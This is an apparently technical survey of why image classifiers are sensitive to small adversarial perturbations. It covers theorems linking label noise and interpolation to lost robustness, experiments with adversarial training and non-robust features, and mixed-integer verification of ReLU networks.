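The column does depend on the dimension. In a unit square with distances in ℓ∞, the neighbourhood of an input has an area of 0.02² = 0.0004. With 10,000 examples, the share therefore falls from 86% to 4%. In a ten-dimensional cube, reaching a share of 86% would take about 2 × 10^19 examples.

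### Wrong outputs close to every input

Belkin and colleagues prove the general version. They assume that the inputs have a positive density everywhere on a closed and bounded region, that every training label has some chance of being wrong, and that the classifier interpolates. For any distance r and any probability below 1, if there are enough training examples, then with at least that probability every input in the region is within r of one where the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier.

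The proof covers the region with finitely many small balls. Each training example has a positive chance of falling in any given ball with a wrong label, so with enough examples every ball contains a mislabeled one. The classifier outputs the wrong label at those examples, so every input in the region is close to a point that is misclassified.

If the classifier also approaches the best possible accuracy, as the weighted average does, the misclassified inputs take up a vanishing share of the region even as they get closer to every input. Belkin and colleagues describe them as small basins around the wrong labels, and propose that this explains why random noise seldom changes a network's output but a targeted search usually finds a small perturbation that does.

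The size of the basins depends on the rule. Another construction divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and interpolates linearly between the corners. If one corner has a wrong label, this rule misclassifies 1/2^d of the simplex in d dimensions, while the nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies about 1/d. Smaller basins improve ordinary accuracy, but the output at the training point itself is still wrong.

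### How much data the effect requires

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) specify a number of examples in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, which the theorem of Belkin and colleagues does not. They measure adversarial risk, the share of inputs that have a point within ε whose predicted class differs from the true class of the original input. This includes inputs that are misclassified without any perturbation. The share of inputs that are classified correctly but lack label resilience is therefore at least the adversarial risk minus the ordinary error.

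Suppose that K balls of radius ε/2 together contain a share c of all inputs, that each ball contains a share of at least b/K, and that the true class is the same throughout each ball. Random mistakes flip each training label with probability η. If

n ≥ (K / (η·b)) · ln(K / q),

then with probability at least 1 − q, every classifier that interpolates the n examples has an adversarial risk of at least c.

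Each training example has probability at least η·b/K of falling in a given ball and having a wrong label. The probability that none of the n examples does so is at most e^(−nηb/K), which the condition keeps at or below q/K. Summing over the K balls, the probability that some ball contains no wrongly labelled example is at most q. So with probability at least 1 − q, every point in every ball is within ε of a wrongly labelled example, since no two points of a ball are more than ε apart.

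In the nearest-neighbour example, 100 balls of radius 0.005 cover the interval, so b = c = 1. For η = 0.01 and q = 0.05, the formula gives 10,000 × ln 2,000 ≈ 76,000 examples. With that many, every input is within 0.01 of a misclassified one.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, dropped the requirements that each ball hold enough data and only one class. If N balls of radius ε/2 are enough to cover a region that contains a share c of the inputs, and

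n ≥ (8N / (c·η)) · ln(2N / q),

the adversarial risk is at least c/4. In both formulas, halving the noise rate doubles the number of examples needed.

The theorem's weak point is the number of balls needed to cover the data space, which is on the order of (1/ε)^d for a d-dimensional cube. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels and ε = 0.2 in ℓ∞, Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that the theorem would need 10^784 examples, while the standard MNIST training set has 60,000.

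A better proof cannot remove this obstacle in general, because Paleka and Sanyal also give a high-dimensional counterexample in which a classifier fits wrong labels without becoming sensitive. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. For any noise rate below 1 and any ε below 1/4 in ℓ2, with high probability some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy examples exactly and has an adversarial risk that tends to zero as d grows. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so the classifier can confine each wrong label to a tiny region that almost no inputs come near.

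Real images are unevenly distributed in input space, and dense clusters reduce the number of examples required. If a share r of the inputs lies in a cube with sides of length ε, one ball covers that cube, and on the order of 1/η examples guarantee an adversarial risk of at least r/4. But clustering does not seem to explain the whole effect either. Paleka and Sanyal compared the theorem with measurements on CIFAR-10, in which 10% wrong labels at ε = 0.004 produced about the same adversarial risk as 70% at ε = 0.001. For these measurements to match the theorem, the images would have to fill a space of fewer than two dimensions, which Paleka and Sanyal call unrealistic.

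Paleka and Sanyal suspect that adversarial risk depends on the kind of function that networks prefer to learn. In their example, all data lie on a line in a plane. One family of classifiers fits each wrong label with a tiny interval on the line, while another uses T-shaped regions, with the foot of the T on the wrong example and a wide bar just above the line. Both fit the same labels, but with the T-shapes a small step off the line takes many correctly classified inputs into a wrong region. Paleka and Sanyal prove that about 1/η examples suffice for a large adversarial risk with the T-shapes. They conjecture that networks with one hidden layer behave similarly, and that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of units.

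A safety engineer cannot infer the loss of resilience from the rate of wrong labels alone, because the kind of mistake matters too. The theorems assume mistakes are spread at random over all examples, but people make more mistakes on unusual images, which have few others nearby. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit human annotators' labels for CIFAR-10, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as resilient as networks trained on the original labels, and more resilient than networks trained with the same rate of random mistakes.

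### Fitting noise smoothly takes many parameters

Bubeck and Sellke ask how steep a function must be to fit noisy data. They consider n examples with d-dimensional inputs, numerical labels between −1 and 1, and a family of functions with p adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a network. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels. Even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ², so a training error below σ² is a sign that the function has fitted noise. If the training error is at most σ² − γ, then with high probability the Lipschitz constant L satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

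L ≥ constant · (γ/σ) · √(n·d / p).

With only about n parameters, enough for an ordinary fit, L is at least of order √d. Keeping L at a constant size takes about n·d parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each, so n·d is about 154 million. By this formula, the lower bound on L is 55 times as high for a family with 50,000 parameters as for one with 154 million.

The main assumption about the data is isoperimetry, which means that a function with a moderate Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. If f has Lipschitz constant L and its inputs have d dimensions, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2·exp(−d·t² / (2c·L²)) for some constant c. The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere has this property. The parameters must also have bounded size, and small changes to them must change the function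 only slightly.

The proof starts with one function, fixed before the data are drawn. Suppose the labels are randomly +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, the function cannot take each value on a sizeable share of the inputs; one of the values has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The function therefore fits n random labels with probability at most about exp(−n·d/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − n·d/L²). This is negligible unless L² is at least about n·d/p.

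The bound is nearly the best possible. In high dimensions, randomly drawn inputs are usually far apart, and a sum of smooth bumps, one around each training input, can fit every label with a bounded Lipschitz constant using n(d + 1) parameters. So a large enough model can fit wrong labels without becoming steep, as long as the inputs are far apart. This is consistent with the result of Belkin and colleagues, who keep the dimension fixed and add data until the inputs are close together.

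The bound concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that the average squared slope can be exponentially small even when the steepest slope is large, so the bound restricts global output-similarity resilience much more directly than the resilience radius at a typical image. The bound also does not guarantee that a model with enough parameters will fit the data smoothly.

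Bubeck and Sellke also compared their result with real data, though they call the comparison highly speculative. Because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with an estimated effective dimension. For MNIST, this gave an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters, near the 0.2 to 3 million at which earlier experiments had found accurate and resilient networks. For ImageNet, it gave 10 to 100 billion, while networks trained for resilience at the time had at most about a billion. Hu and colleagues later obtained gains with larger networks, which is consistent with a need for more parameters, although their networks also differed in design.

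Later work has weakened the assumptions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* points out that nearly all results on benign overfitting in networks require many more dimensions than examples, so results without this condition matter. One bound in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) holds for any distribution on a bounded region and any number of parameters, but it grows only as n^(1/d) for n examples in d dimensions. With 50,000 examples, this factor is 50,000 in one dimension and 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions.

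*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the √(n·d/p) bound to data with more frequent extreme values than isoperimetry permits. The extension requires the complexity of the model family, roughly p times a logarithm, to be at most 61n. For much larger models, the bound drops to about n·√d/p, and Peter constructs data for which this lower bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

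Peter also reports two results by others. In 2023, Bombari and colleagues showed that random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, can remain sensitive at every size. In 2026, Shmalo proved the original conjecture for two-layer networks up to one logarithmic factor. That conjecture puts no limit on the size of the weights.

### A cost for every interpolating method

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a limit that applies however many parameters a model has and however it was trained. In their setting the inputs fill a cube of fixed dimension d, and each label is the value of a smooth function plus random noise. They measure the largest squared error within ε of a new input, averaged over inputs. The cost of interpolation depends on n·ε^d, which is proportional to the number of training examples near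 an input:

- If n·ε^d is close to zero, interpolation adds an error proportional to it.
- If it is of order 1 or larger, the worst-case error does not approach zero, however much data there is.
- Once it exceeds a multiple of log n, the error grows like log(n·ε^d), and always predicting zero eventually does better.

An interpolating function has to pass through every noisy label, and the largest error among nearby labels tends to grow with their number. Peng and Yang call the result a "curse of sample size". A fit that may miss each label by a suitable multiple of √(log n) avoids this problem.

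They illustrate this with 80 noisy values of the function x³ − x between −2 and 2. The table gives median squared errors over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Fits every label | Error at ε = 0 | Error at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | no | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Weighted average with unlimited weights | yes | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | yes | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | yes | 0.823 | 2.639 |

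The weighted average is the clearest case of benign overfitting becoming harmful. Its ordinary error is close to the local polynomial's, but its error under perturbation is five times as large.

Peng and Yang's conclusion that interpolating networks are fundamentally incapable of resilience to such perturbations is too broad for image classifiers. Their theorem concerns the worst case over all smooth functions, with noise in every label and a dimension that stays fixed as the data grow. The critical perturbation size is of order n^(−1/d), which is almost the full width of the cube for 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions. Peng and Yang also observe that higher dimensions weaken the effect.

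However, high dimensions do not always protect an interpolating model. Peng and Yang cite Hao and Zhang (2024) on linear regression, where the ordinary error of the smallest-weight interpolating solution converges to the best possible value while its adversarial risk can grow without limit. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) makes a related observation that may explain why. Replacing one noisy training example can change the fitted function noticeably, but mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error. An adversary can choose a perturbation in those same directions.

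### Sensitivity without wrong labels

The theorems on label noise show that a network becomes sensitive if it fits all the wrong labels in densely packed training data. A network that is resilient around such data therefore cannot have fitted all of them. However, a network can also be sensitive without having fitted any wrong labels. The two-unit network in the worked example, which was never trained on data, has a resilience radius of zero at (0.5, 0.5).

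Sanyal and colleagues prove a stronger statement for trained classifiers. Their inputs lie in small discs around the points of a square grid, and the class depends on whether the sum of the two grid coordinates is even or odd. All labels are correct, and the discs are arranged so that a straight line can separate the classes. As the training data grow, the ordinary error of a line that fits them tends to zero. Yet for perturbations above a certain size, every such line has an adversarial error of at least 0.05%. A classifier that finds the nearest grid point and checks the sum has no adversarial error, even for somewhat larger perturbations. The lines' small error therefore comes from restricting the classifiers to straight lines, not from wrong labels or a lasting gap between training and test error.

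## Training experiments on overfitting and sensitivity

Fitting wrong labels can make a classifier sensitive, but the theorems do not establish how much of an ordinary network's sensitivity comes from fitting them. To investigate, researchers have changed the labels, the images or the length of training and measured how sensitive the resulting networks are. Wrong labels made the networks more sensitive. But overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because linear classifiers that hardly overfit are also easy to fool, and many adversarial examples exploit patterns that hold for new data.

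### Searching for a harmful perturbation

Most of the experiments measure sensitivity by attacking the network. For each test image, a program searches for a perturbation no larger than ε that makes the network choose a wrong class. The usual search is projected gradient descent, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, describe for ℓ∞. It relies on the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The search works as follows:

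1. Start from a random perturbation with every coordinate between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any coordinate of the perturbation that has left the range from −ε to ε, and return to step 2.

On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues typically used ten search steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255. The error under attack is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after the search. It only approximates the share of images without label resilience, because it includes images that the network already got wrong and leaves out images whose harmful perturbations the search failed to find.

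### Adding wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested their theorem on a simple task. They took one "0" and one "1" from MNIST and produced 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one or the other. They then flipped a chosen share of the labels, trained a small network and attacked it with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to ε = 64/255.

When the pixel noise was slight, all examples of a digit looked almost the same, so the network could not fit the flipped labels, and its error under attack stayed low. With much stronger pixel noise, the network could tell the examples apart and fitted every label. Over a range of flip rates, its error on unperturbed test images stayed very close to zero while its error under attack rose steeply. Because the pixel noise changed too, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of fitting the wrong labels, but it suggests that they increase error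 under attack only once the network has fitted them.

The order of events during training supports the same conclusion. After 20 iterations, the network had learned the correct labels but not the flipped ones, and the attack produced few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, the network had also fitted the flipped labels, and the attack produced many more. In the network's last hidden layer, most of these adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, as expected from the theorem.

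Sanyal and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full MNIST dataset with a larger network, giving random labels to part of the training set. The error under attack again rose sharply with the share of random labels, while the ordinary error rose much more slowly.

These results support the claim that fitting wrong labels causes sensitivity, but they do not show that wrong labels cause most of the sensitivity of networks trained on ordinary data. Sanyal and colleagues say that networks are far more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them. In another experiment, they changed sensitivity without adding wrong labels. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with both detailed and broad class labels. They trained one network on the detailed classes and then added up its scores within each broad class. It had a lower error under attack at every ε than a network trained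 directly on the broad classes.

### Comparing thousands of networks

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) looked for a link between sensitivity and overfitting in the ordinary sense, a gap between training and test accuracy. They measured sensitivity with the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of each class probability with respect to each input coordinate. Its norm ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. Adding random noise of small variance v to each coordinate produces an expected squared change in the output of about v·‖J‖².

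Novak and colleagues compared 2,160 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different widths, depths and training settings, all of which classified every training image correctly. Networks with a larger average Jacobian norm on test images tended to have a larger generalisation gap, and the same was true on three other image datasets. They also trained pairs of networks that differed in one respect, such as whether the labels were true or random, or whether the training data included shifted copies of the images. The network that generalised worse was consistently more sensitive.

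This is good evidence that overfitting and sensitivity are correlated, but not that overfitting causes sensitivity. Novak and colleagues interpret the correlation as sensitivity leading to overfitting. Small perturbations seldom change what an image shows, so a less sensitive function is more likely to classify new images correctly.

As Novak and colleagues note, the Jacobian norm also measures the response to random noise, whereas label resilience depends on the worst perturbation. Nor does the norm reliably predict whether the network classifies an individual image correctly. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but the network was stable at some other images it misclassified, with norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

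### Adversarial training

The most direct way to make a network less sensitive is to train it on the perturbations that fool it. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise

Σ_i max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x_i + r), y_i),

where x_i is a training image, y_i its label and r a perturbation. For each batch of images, the program first searches for harmful perturbations, usually by projected gradient descent. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their original labels. The old perturbations may no longer fool the changed network, so the program searches again for every batch. With ten search steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

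*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the method practical with a single-step search, r = ε·sign(gradient). Half of the training loss came from the original images and half from the perturbed ones. On MNIST with ε = 0.25 in ℓ∞, the error under this attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size had almost no effect, leaving the error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit comes from the search. A longer search might have found more failures in the trained network.

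*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for CIFAR-10, from a 100-step ℓ∞ attack. The table shows the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training | No attack | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

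The gain under attack is very large, but the error without an attack roughly doubles, from 5.9% to 12.2%. The attack targeted one wrong class for each image, so a search for any wrong class might lower the values in the last three columns further.

The effect of adversarial training on accuracy depends on the task. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it reduced a large network's error on unperturbed MNIST images from 1.14% to 0.78%. On CIFAR-10, Sanyal and colleagues found that accuracy fell further as the perturbations used in training grew. At ε = 1 in ℓ2, test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 81.62% and training accuracy from 99.98% to 86.03%, so the network no longer interpolated the training data.

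Sanyal and colleagues examined the training images that adversarially trained networks fail to fit. Some are mislabelled, and failing to fit them does no harm. Others are correctly labelled but look unlike the rest of their class. Ordinary training memorises these unusual images, which helps the network classify similar images in the test set. An adversarially trained network tends to misclassify both the unusual training images and the similar test images. On this account, part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training comes from not memorising unusual images.

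Their direct test of this idea is weaker than it first appears. They gave random labels to 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images (15%). An adversarially trained network then disagreed with the training labels on 997 images, 994 of which had randomised labels. But it still reproduced about 8,000 of the randomised labels, only about 900 of which would have been right by chance. Adversarial training avoided fitting some of the noise, but this is unlikely to account for all of its benefit.

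### Resilience lost late in training

In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving, or at least does not get much worse, long after a network has fitted its training data. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, by contrast, the error under attack on test images reached its minimum shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight changes. It then rose until the end of training, although the error under attack on training images continued to fall. The table gives their results for ℓ∞.

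| Images | ε | Lowest test error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy for overfitting is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the version of the network that best resisted attacks on them. Its test error under attack was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best version on the test set. Penalties on large weights, blanked-out patches and blended images all gave higher errors at the end of training, between 48.8% and 55.2%. Only adding extra images labelled by another classifier clearly improved on early stopping alone, and this also needed early stopping to reach its best error of 40.2%.

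Early stopping also explained much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a method that balances accuracy against resilience, had a reported error under attack of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues matched this with an older method and early stopping. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its error rose to 50.6%.

This experiment gives the overfitting claim its clearest support outside the study of wrong labels, because the network keeps improving on perturbed training images while getting worse on perturbed test images. But on CIFAR-10, this overfitting accounts for only 8.2 percentage points of the 51.4% error, which was still 43.2% at its lowest during training. The experiment also does not explain why ordinary training produces such sensitive networks.

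Rice and colleagues varied the width of their networks and found that larger ones, although they can memorise more, had a lower error under attack, apart from a temporary rise at intermediate widths. Longer training increased this error at every width. "Overfitting" in the sense of having many parameters is therefore a poor predictor of sensitivity, which agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that fitting noise smoothly takes more parameters.

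### Adversarial examples that carry over to other networks

The earliest experiments gave reasons to doubt that overfitting was the main cause of sensitivity. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second. They then searched for the smallest perturbations that fooled each network on the test images, and tested the perturbed images on the other networks. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of about 1.7, which was increased to 2.8 in a second round.

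| What the network received | Error, original size | Error, enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples for a network trained on the same half | 6–26% | 96–98% |
| Adversarial examples for a network trained on the other half | 5–8% | 22–50% |
| Random noise of about the same size | 2–3% | 3% |

Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks trained on different images. They did so two to four times as often as random noise when the perturbations were their original size, and about eight to eighteen times as often when the perturbations were enlarged. This should not happen if adversarial examples come only from the peculiarities of particular training images. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting" to one model or one selection of data.

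The enlarged examples fooled the other network nearly every time when both networks had trained on the same half of the data, but at most 50% of the time when they had trained on different halves. Overfitting to the particular training sample could explain this difference. The two halves could also contain similar labelling mistakes, since they come from one collection.

Szegedy and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST that got 6.7% of the training images and 7.4% of the test images wrong, so it had not interpolated the training data and the gap between the two errors was small. Yet perturbations with an average ℓ2 size of about 1.7 were enough to make it misclassify every training image. A network with two hidden layers that fitted the training data perfectly needed perturbations of about 1.6. So overfitting is not necessary for sensitivity, at least not in the sense of interpolation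 or of a large gap between training and test error. A very strong penalty on the weights raised the average perturbation needed for the linear classifier to 3.9, but its training error rose to 21.2%.

### Near-linear behaviour and shared neurons

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are sensitive because they are too linear, which is almost the opposite of the idea that they are too flexible. Consider a score w·x, where x has n coordinates and the weights have average absolute size m. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the worst choice is r = ε·sign(w), which moves every coordinate in the harmful direction and changes the score by

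ε·m·n.

If all n weights have the same size m, random changes of ±ε mostly cancel and typically alter the score by only ε·m·√n. The worst perturbation then changes the score √n times as much as a random one, which is 28 times as much for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 1,000 times as much for a million pixels. This explains why networks tolerate random noise but not perturbations found by a targeted search, and the explanation doesn't depend on wrong labels or small basins around them.

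Modern networks with ReLU units are piecewise linear. The success of the single-step attack suggests that the pieces, or runs of similar pieces, are fairly large. If a network's output varied erratically around each image, the gradient at the image would be a poor guide to the output some distance away. One step with ε = 0.25 fooled a deep MNIST network on 89.4% of test images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. The same step raised the error of a linear classifier that distinguishes threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%.

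Linearity can also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, shows two linear classifiers trained to separate threes from sevens on different subsets of MNIST. Their weights are similar, so similar perturbations fool both.

This account counts against the claim that sensitivity arises because an overly flexible network fits its training examples too closely, but it is incomplete. The lead of the winning class is also a sum over coordinates, so when the classes differ clearly in most pixels, the lead can grow with n as fast as the effect of the worst perturbation. High dimension does harm only if the classifier puts much of its weight on pixels or directions in which the classes differ little. Overfitting could be one reason training produces such weights.

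Superposition, in which a network represents several concepts with the same neurons, might add to the effect. Suppose a layer stores three concepts of strengths a, b and c in two neurons, as directions 120 degrees apart. A later layer that reads off the first concept then gets a − b/2 − c/2. Changing each strength by at most t can change this reading by up to 2t, compared with at most t if each concept had its own neuron. Storing more concepts adds more such terms, again without requiring any wrong labels.

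Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons and those that most strongly activated random combinations of neurons. Judging by eye, they found recognisable common themes in both kinds of collection, so the network's concepts did not seem to belong to individual neurons. This is consistent with the idea that sharing neurons causes sensitivity, but does not establish it. An experiment to test that idea would have to vary the amount of sharing while keeping the data and the accuracy the same.

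### Fragile patterns that predict well

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that classifiers give weight to such directions because doing so helps them classify new data. They call a numerical property of an image useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robustly useful if it still correlates after the worst permitted perturbation. Ordinary training rewards any useful property, including those that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

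Their main experiment tests whether such fragile patterns are predictive by themselves. They perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, so that a picture of a cat, for example, was classified as a dog. They then labelled the image "dog". In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they always replaced a given class with the same other class. Every label looks wrong to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in 2026.

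| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, 2026 repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that had learned only from visible shapes would call a cat in the test set a dog and get almost nothing right. The correct answers must come from patterns in the perturbations, which evidently also occur in ordinary test images.

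This result counts against the claim as Rueß and Burton worded it, because they attributed sensitivity to overfitting, while the perturbations here exploit patterns that also hold for new data. It also offers a reason why adversarial training lowers accuracy, since that training discourages the network from using predictive but fragile patterns. And it explains why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on different samples can learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this last explanation with five network designs. The better a design learned from the relabelled images, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled it.

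Ilyas and colleagues concede that sensitivity may have other causes as well, and mention adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile patterns are useful in any real sense. One reason for doubt is that the test images come from the same collection as the training images. A pattern might be a by-product of how the CIFAR-10 images were gathered or compressed, in which case it would predict well on the test set but fail on images from a road camera. An engineer could reasonably call reliance on such a pattern overfitting to the collection, but this is a broader sense of overfitting than the theorems use, and comparing training and test error within the collection would not reveal it.

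In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns from the images. Starting from an unrelated image, they adjusted the pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original training image. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a partly resilient network. In the 2026 repetition, its accuracy on test images was 42.2% at ε = 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Changing the data alone can therefore reduce sensitivity, but only to small perturbations. Crawford and colleagues traced the shortfall to new fragile patterns the network had learned from the altered images.

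### Weaknesses peculiar to one network

Crawford and colleagues also tested how many adversarial examples exploit any shared patterns. They attacked one network and then gave both the original and the perturbed image to four others with the same design and training procedure but different random starting weights. They scored the change in the four networks' average output, with a score of 1 meaning that the change was as large as between two ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the perturbation exploited a weakness of the attacked network alone, which they call an adversarial bug. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.1.

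| ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Two further tests support the distinction. In the first, Crawford and colleagues deliberately produced adversarial examples that did not affect the other networks, then trained new networks on them using the method of Ilyas and colleagues. The new networks were 11.3% and 7.8% accurate on ordinary images, about what guessing would achieve. In the second test, the examples were randomly cropped, flipped, slightly rotated or changed in colour. The attacked network then returned to the original class in about 86% of cases, compared with 4.5% for ordinary adversarial examples.

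The patterns of Ilyas and colleagues explain most failures of ordinarily trained networks at ε = 5/255 and above, but fewer than half of those at 1/255. Overfitting may therefore play some part at the smallest perturbations, where the failures are accidents of one training run. Crawford and colleagues link these failures to sharp dips in the loss around the perturbed image. They reduced the failures with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly. Accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1% at ε = 1/255 but stayed below 1% at 8/255, and the perturbation needed to alter the shared patterns did not grow. Adversarial training roughly quadrupled that perturbation, from 0.013 to 0.051 in ℓ∞.

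Crawford and colleagues did not vary the number of wrong labels, so it is still unknown whether overfitting causes the bugs. Their score also does not measure overfitting, because networks trained on the same images learn the same wrong labels. An adversarial example close to a mislabelled training image could therefore fool all five networks and count as a shared pattern.

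## Verifying the resilience of particular networks

A verifier takes the weights of one trained network and either proves that the network is resilient or finds a perturbation that shows it is not. Current verifiers can do this around single inputs for networks with thousands of units. They can check a whole input space only for much smaller networks, and for classifiers they usually have to exclude low-confidence predictions.

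### From a local question to constraints

To check whether a network is locally ε-resilient at an input x, a verifier searches for an input x' within ε of x that the network labels differently. If it finds one, running the network once on x' confirms the failure. If it proves that no such x' exists, the network is locally ε-resilient at x.

Most of this search involves only linear constraints, which computers handle well. In ℓ∞, "within ε of x" means that every coordinate of x' lies between x_i − ε and x_i + ε. The weighted sums inside the network are linear equations. The ReLU units are the exception, because each has two pieces. Cheng and colleagues encode a unit with a variable b that can only be 0 or 1 and a large constant M. Write a for the weighted sum that enters the unit and h for its output:

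- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ a + M·(1 − b)
- h ≤ M·b

If b is 1, the second and third constraints force h to equal a, and the first then rules out a negative a. If b is 0, the first and last constraints force h to be 0, and the second then rules out a positive a. Together the constraints describe ReLU exactly, provided M is at least the largest possible absolute value of a. Problems of this kind, with linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers, are called mixed-integer programs, and several commercial solvers exist for them.

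The two-unit network from the worked example, z = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows the method. Take the input (0.8, 0.8), which the network labels "obstacle" because z is at least 1, and let ε be 0.25 in ℓ∞. Both coordinates of x' then lie between 0.55 and 1. The sum x1 + x2 is always positive, so the first unit needs no binary variable. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.45 and 0.45, so the second unit needs one, with M = 0.45. Two cases remain:

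- If b = 1, then x1 ≥ x2 and z = 2·x1, which is at least 1.1.
- If b = 0, then x1 ≤ x2 and z = x1 + x2, which is also at least 1.1.

z cannot fall below 1 in either case, so the network is 0.25-resilient at this input. With ε = 0.35, the coordinates can go down to 0.45, and the second case allows z = 0.9 at (0.45, 0.45), which is a counterexample. As Katz and colleagues point out, a binary search between an ε that passes the check and one that fails gives the resilience radius to any desired precision. Here the search would converge to 0.3.

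Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm can quickly find one or rule one out for every network. With 300 undecided units, there are 2^300 combinations of binary values, or about 2 × 10^90. Practical verifiers therefore have to avoid checking most of them.

### Avoiding most of the cases

The simplest way to do so is interval arithmetic, which Cheng and colleagues use before they call the solver. It starts from the permitted range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each weighted sum. A unit whose sum is always positive or always negative needs no binary variable, as with the first unit above. For the other units, the intervals give a small M, which helps because solvers begin by letting b take any value between 0 and 1, and the resulting estimate is poor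 if M is large.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on a digit classifier with 200 hidden units, using ten local problems about particular images, each with a time limit of one hour. The solver solved three of them with M fixed at 10,000, four with M computed by interval arithmetic, and eight with tighter bounds that take several layers into account at once. On a smaller network, however, computing the tighter bounds lengthened one check from 0.3 seconds to two and a half minutes.

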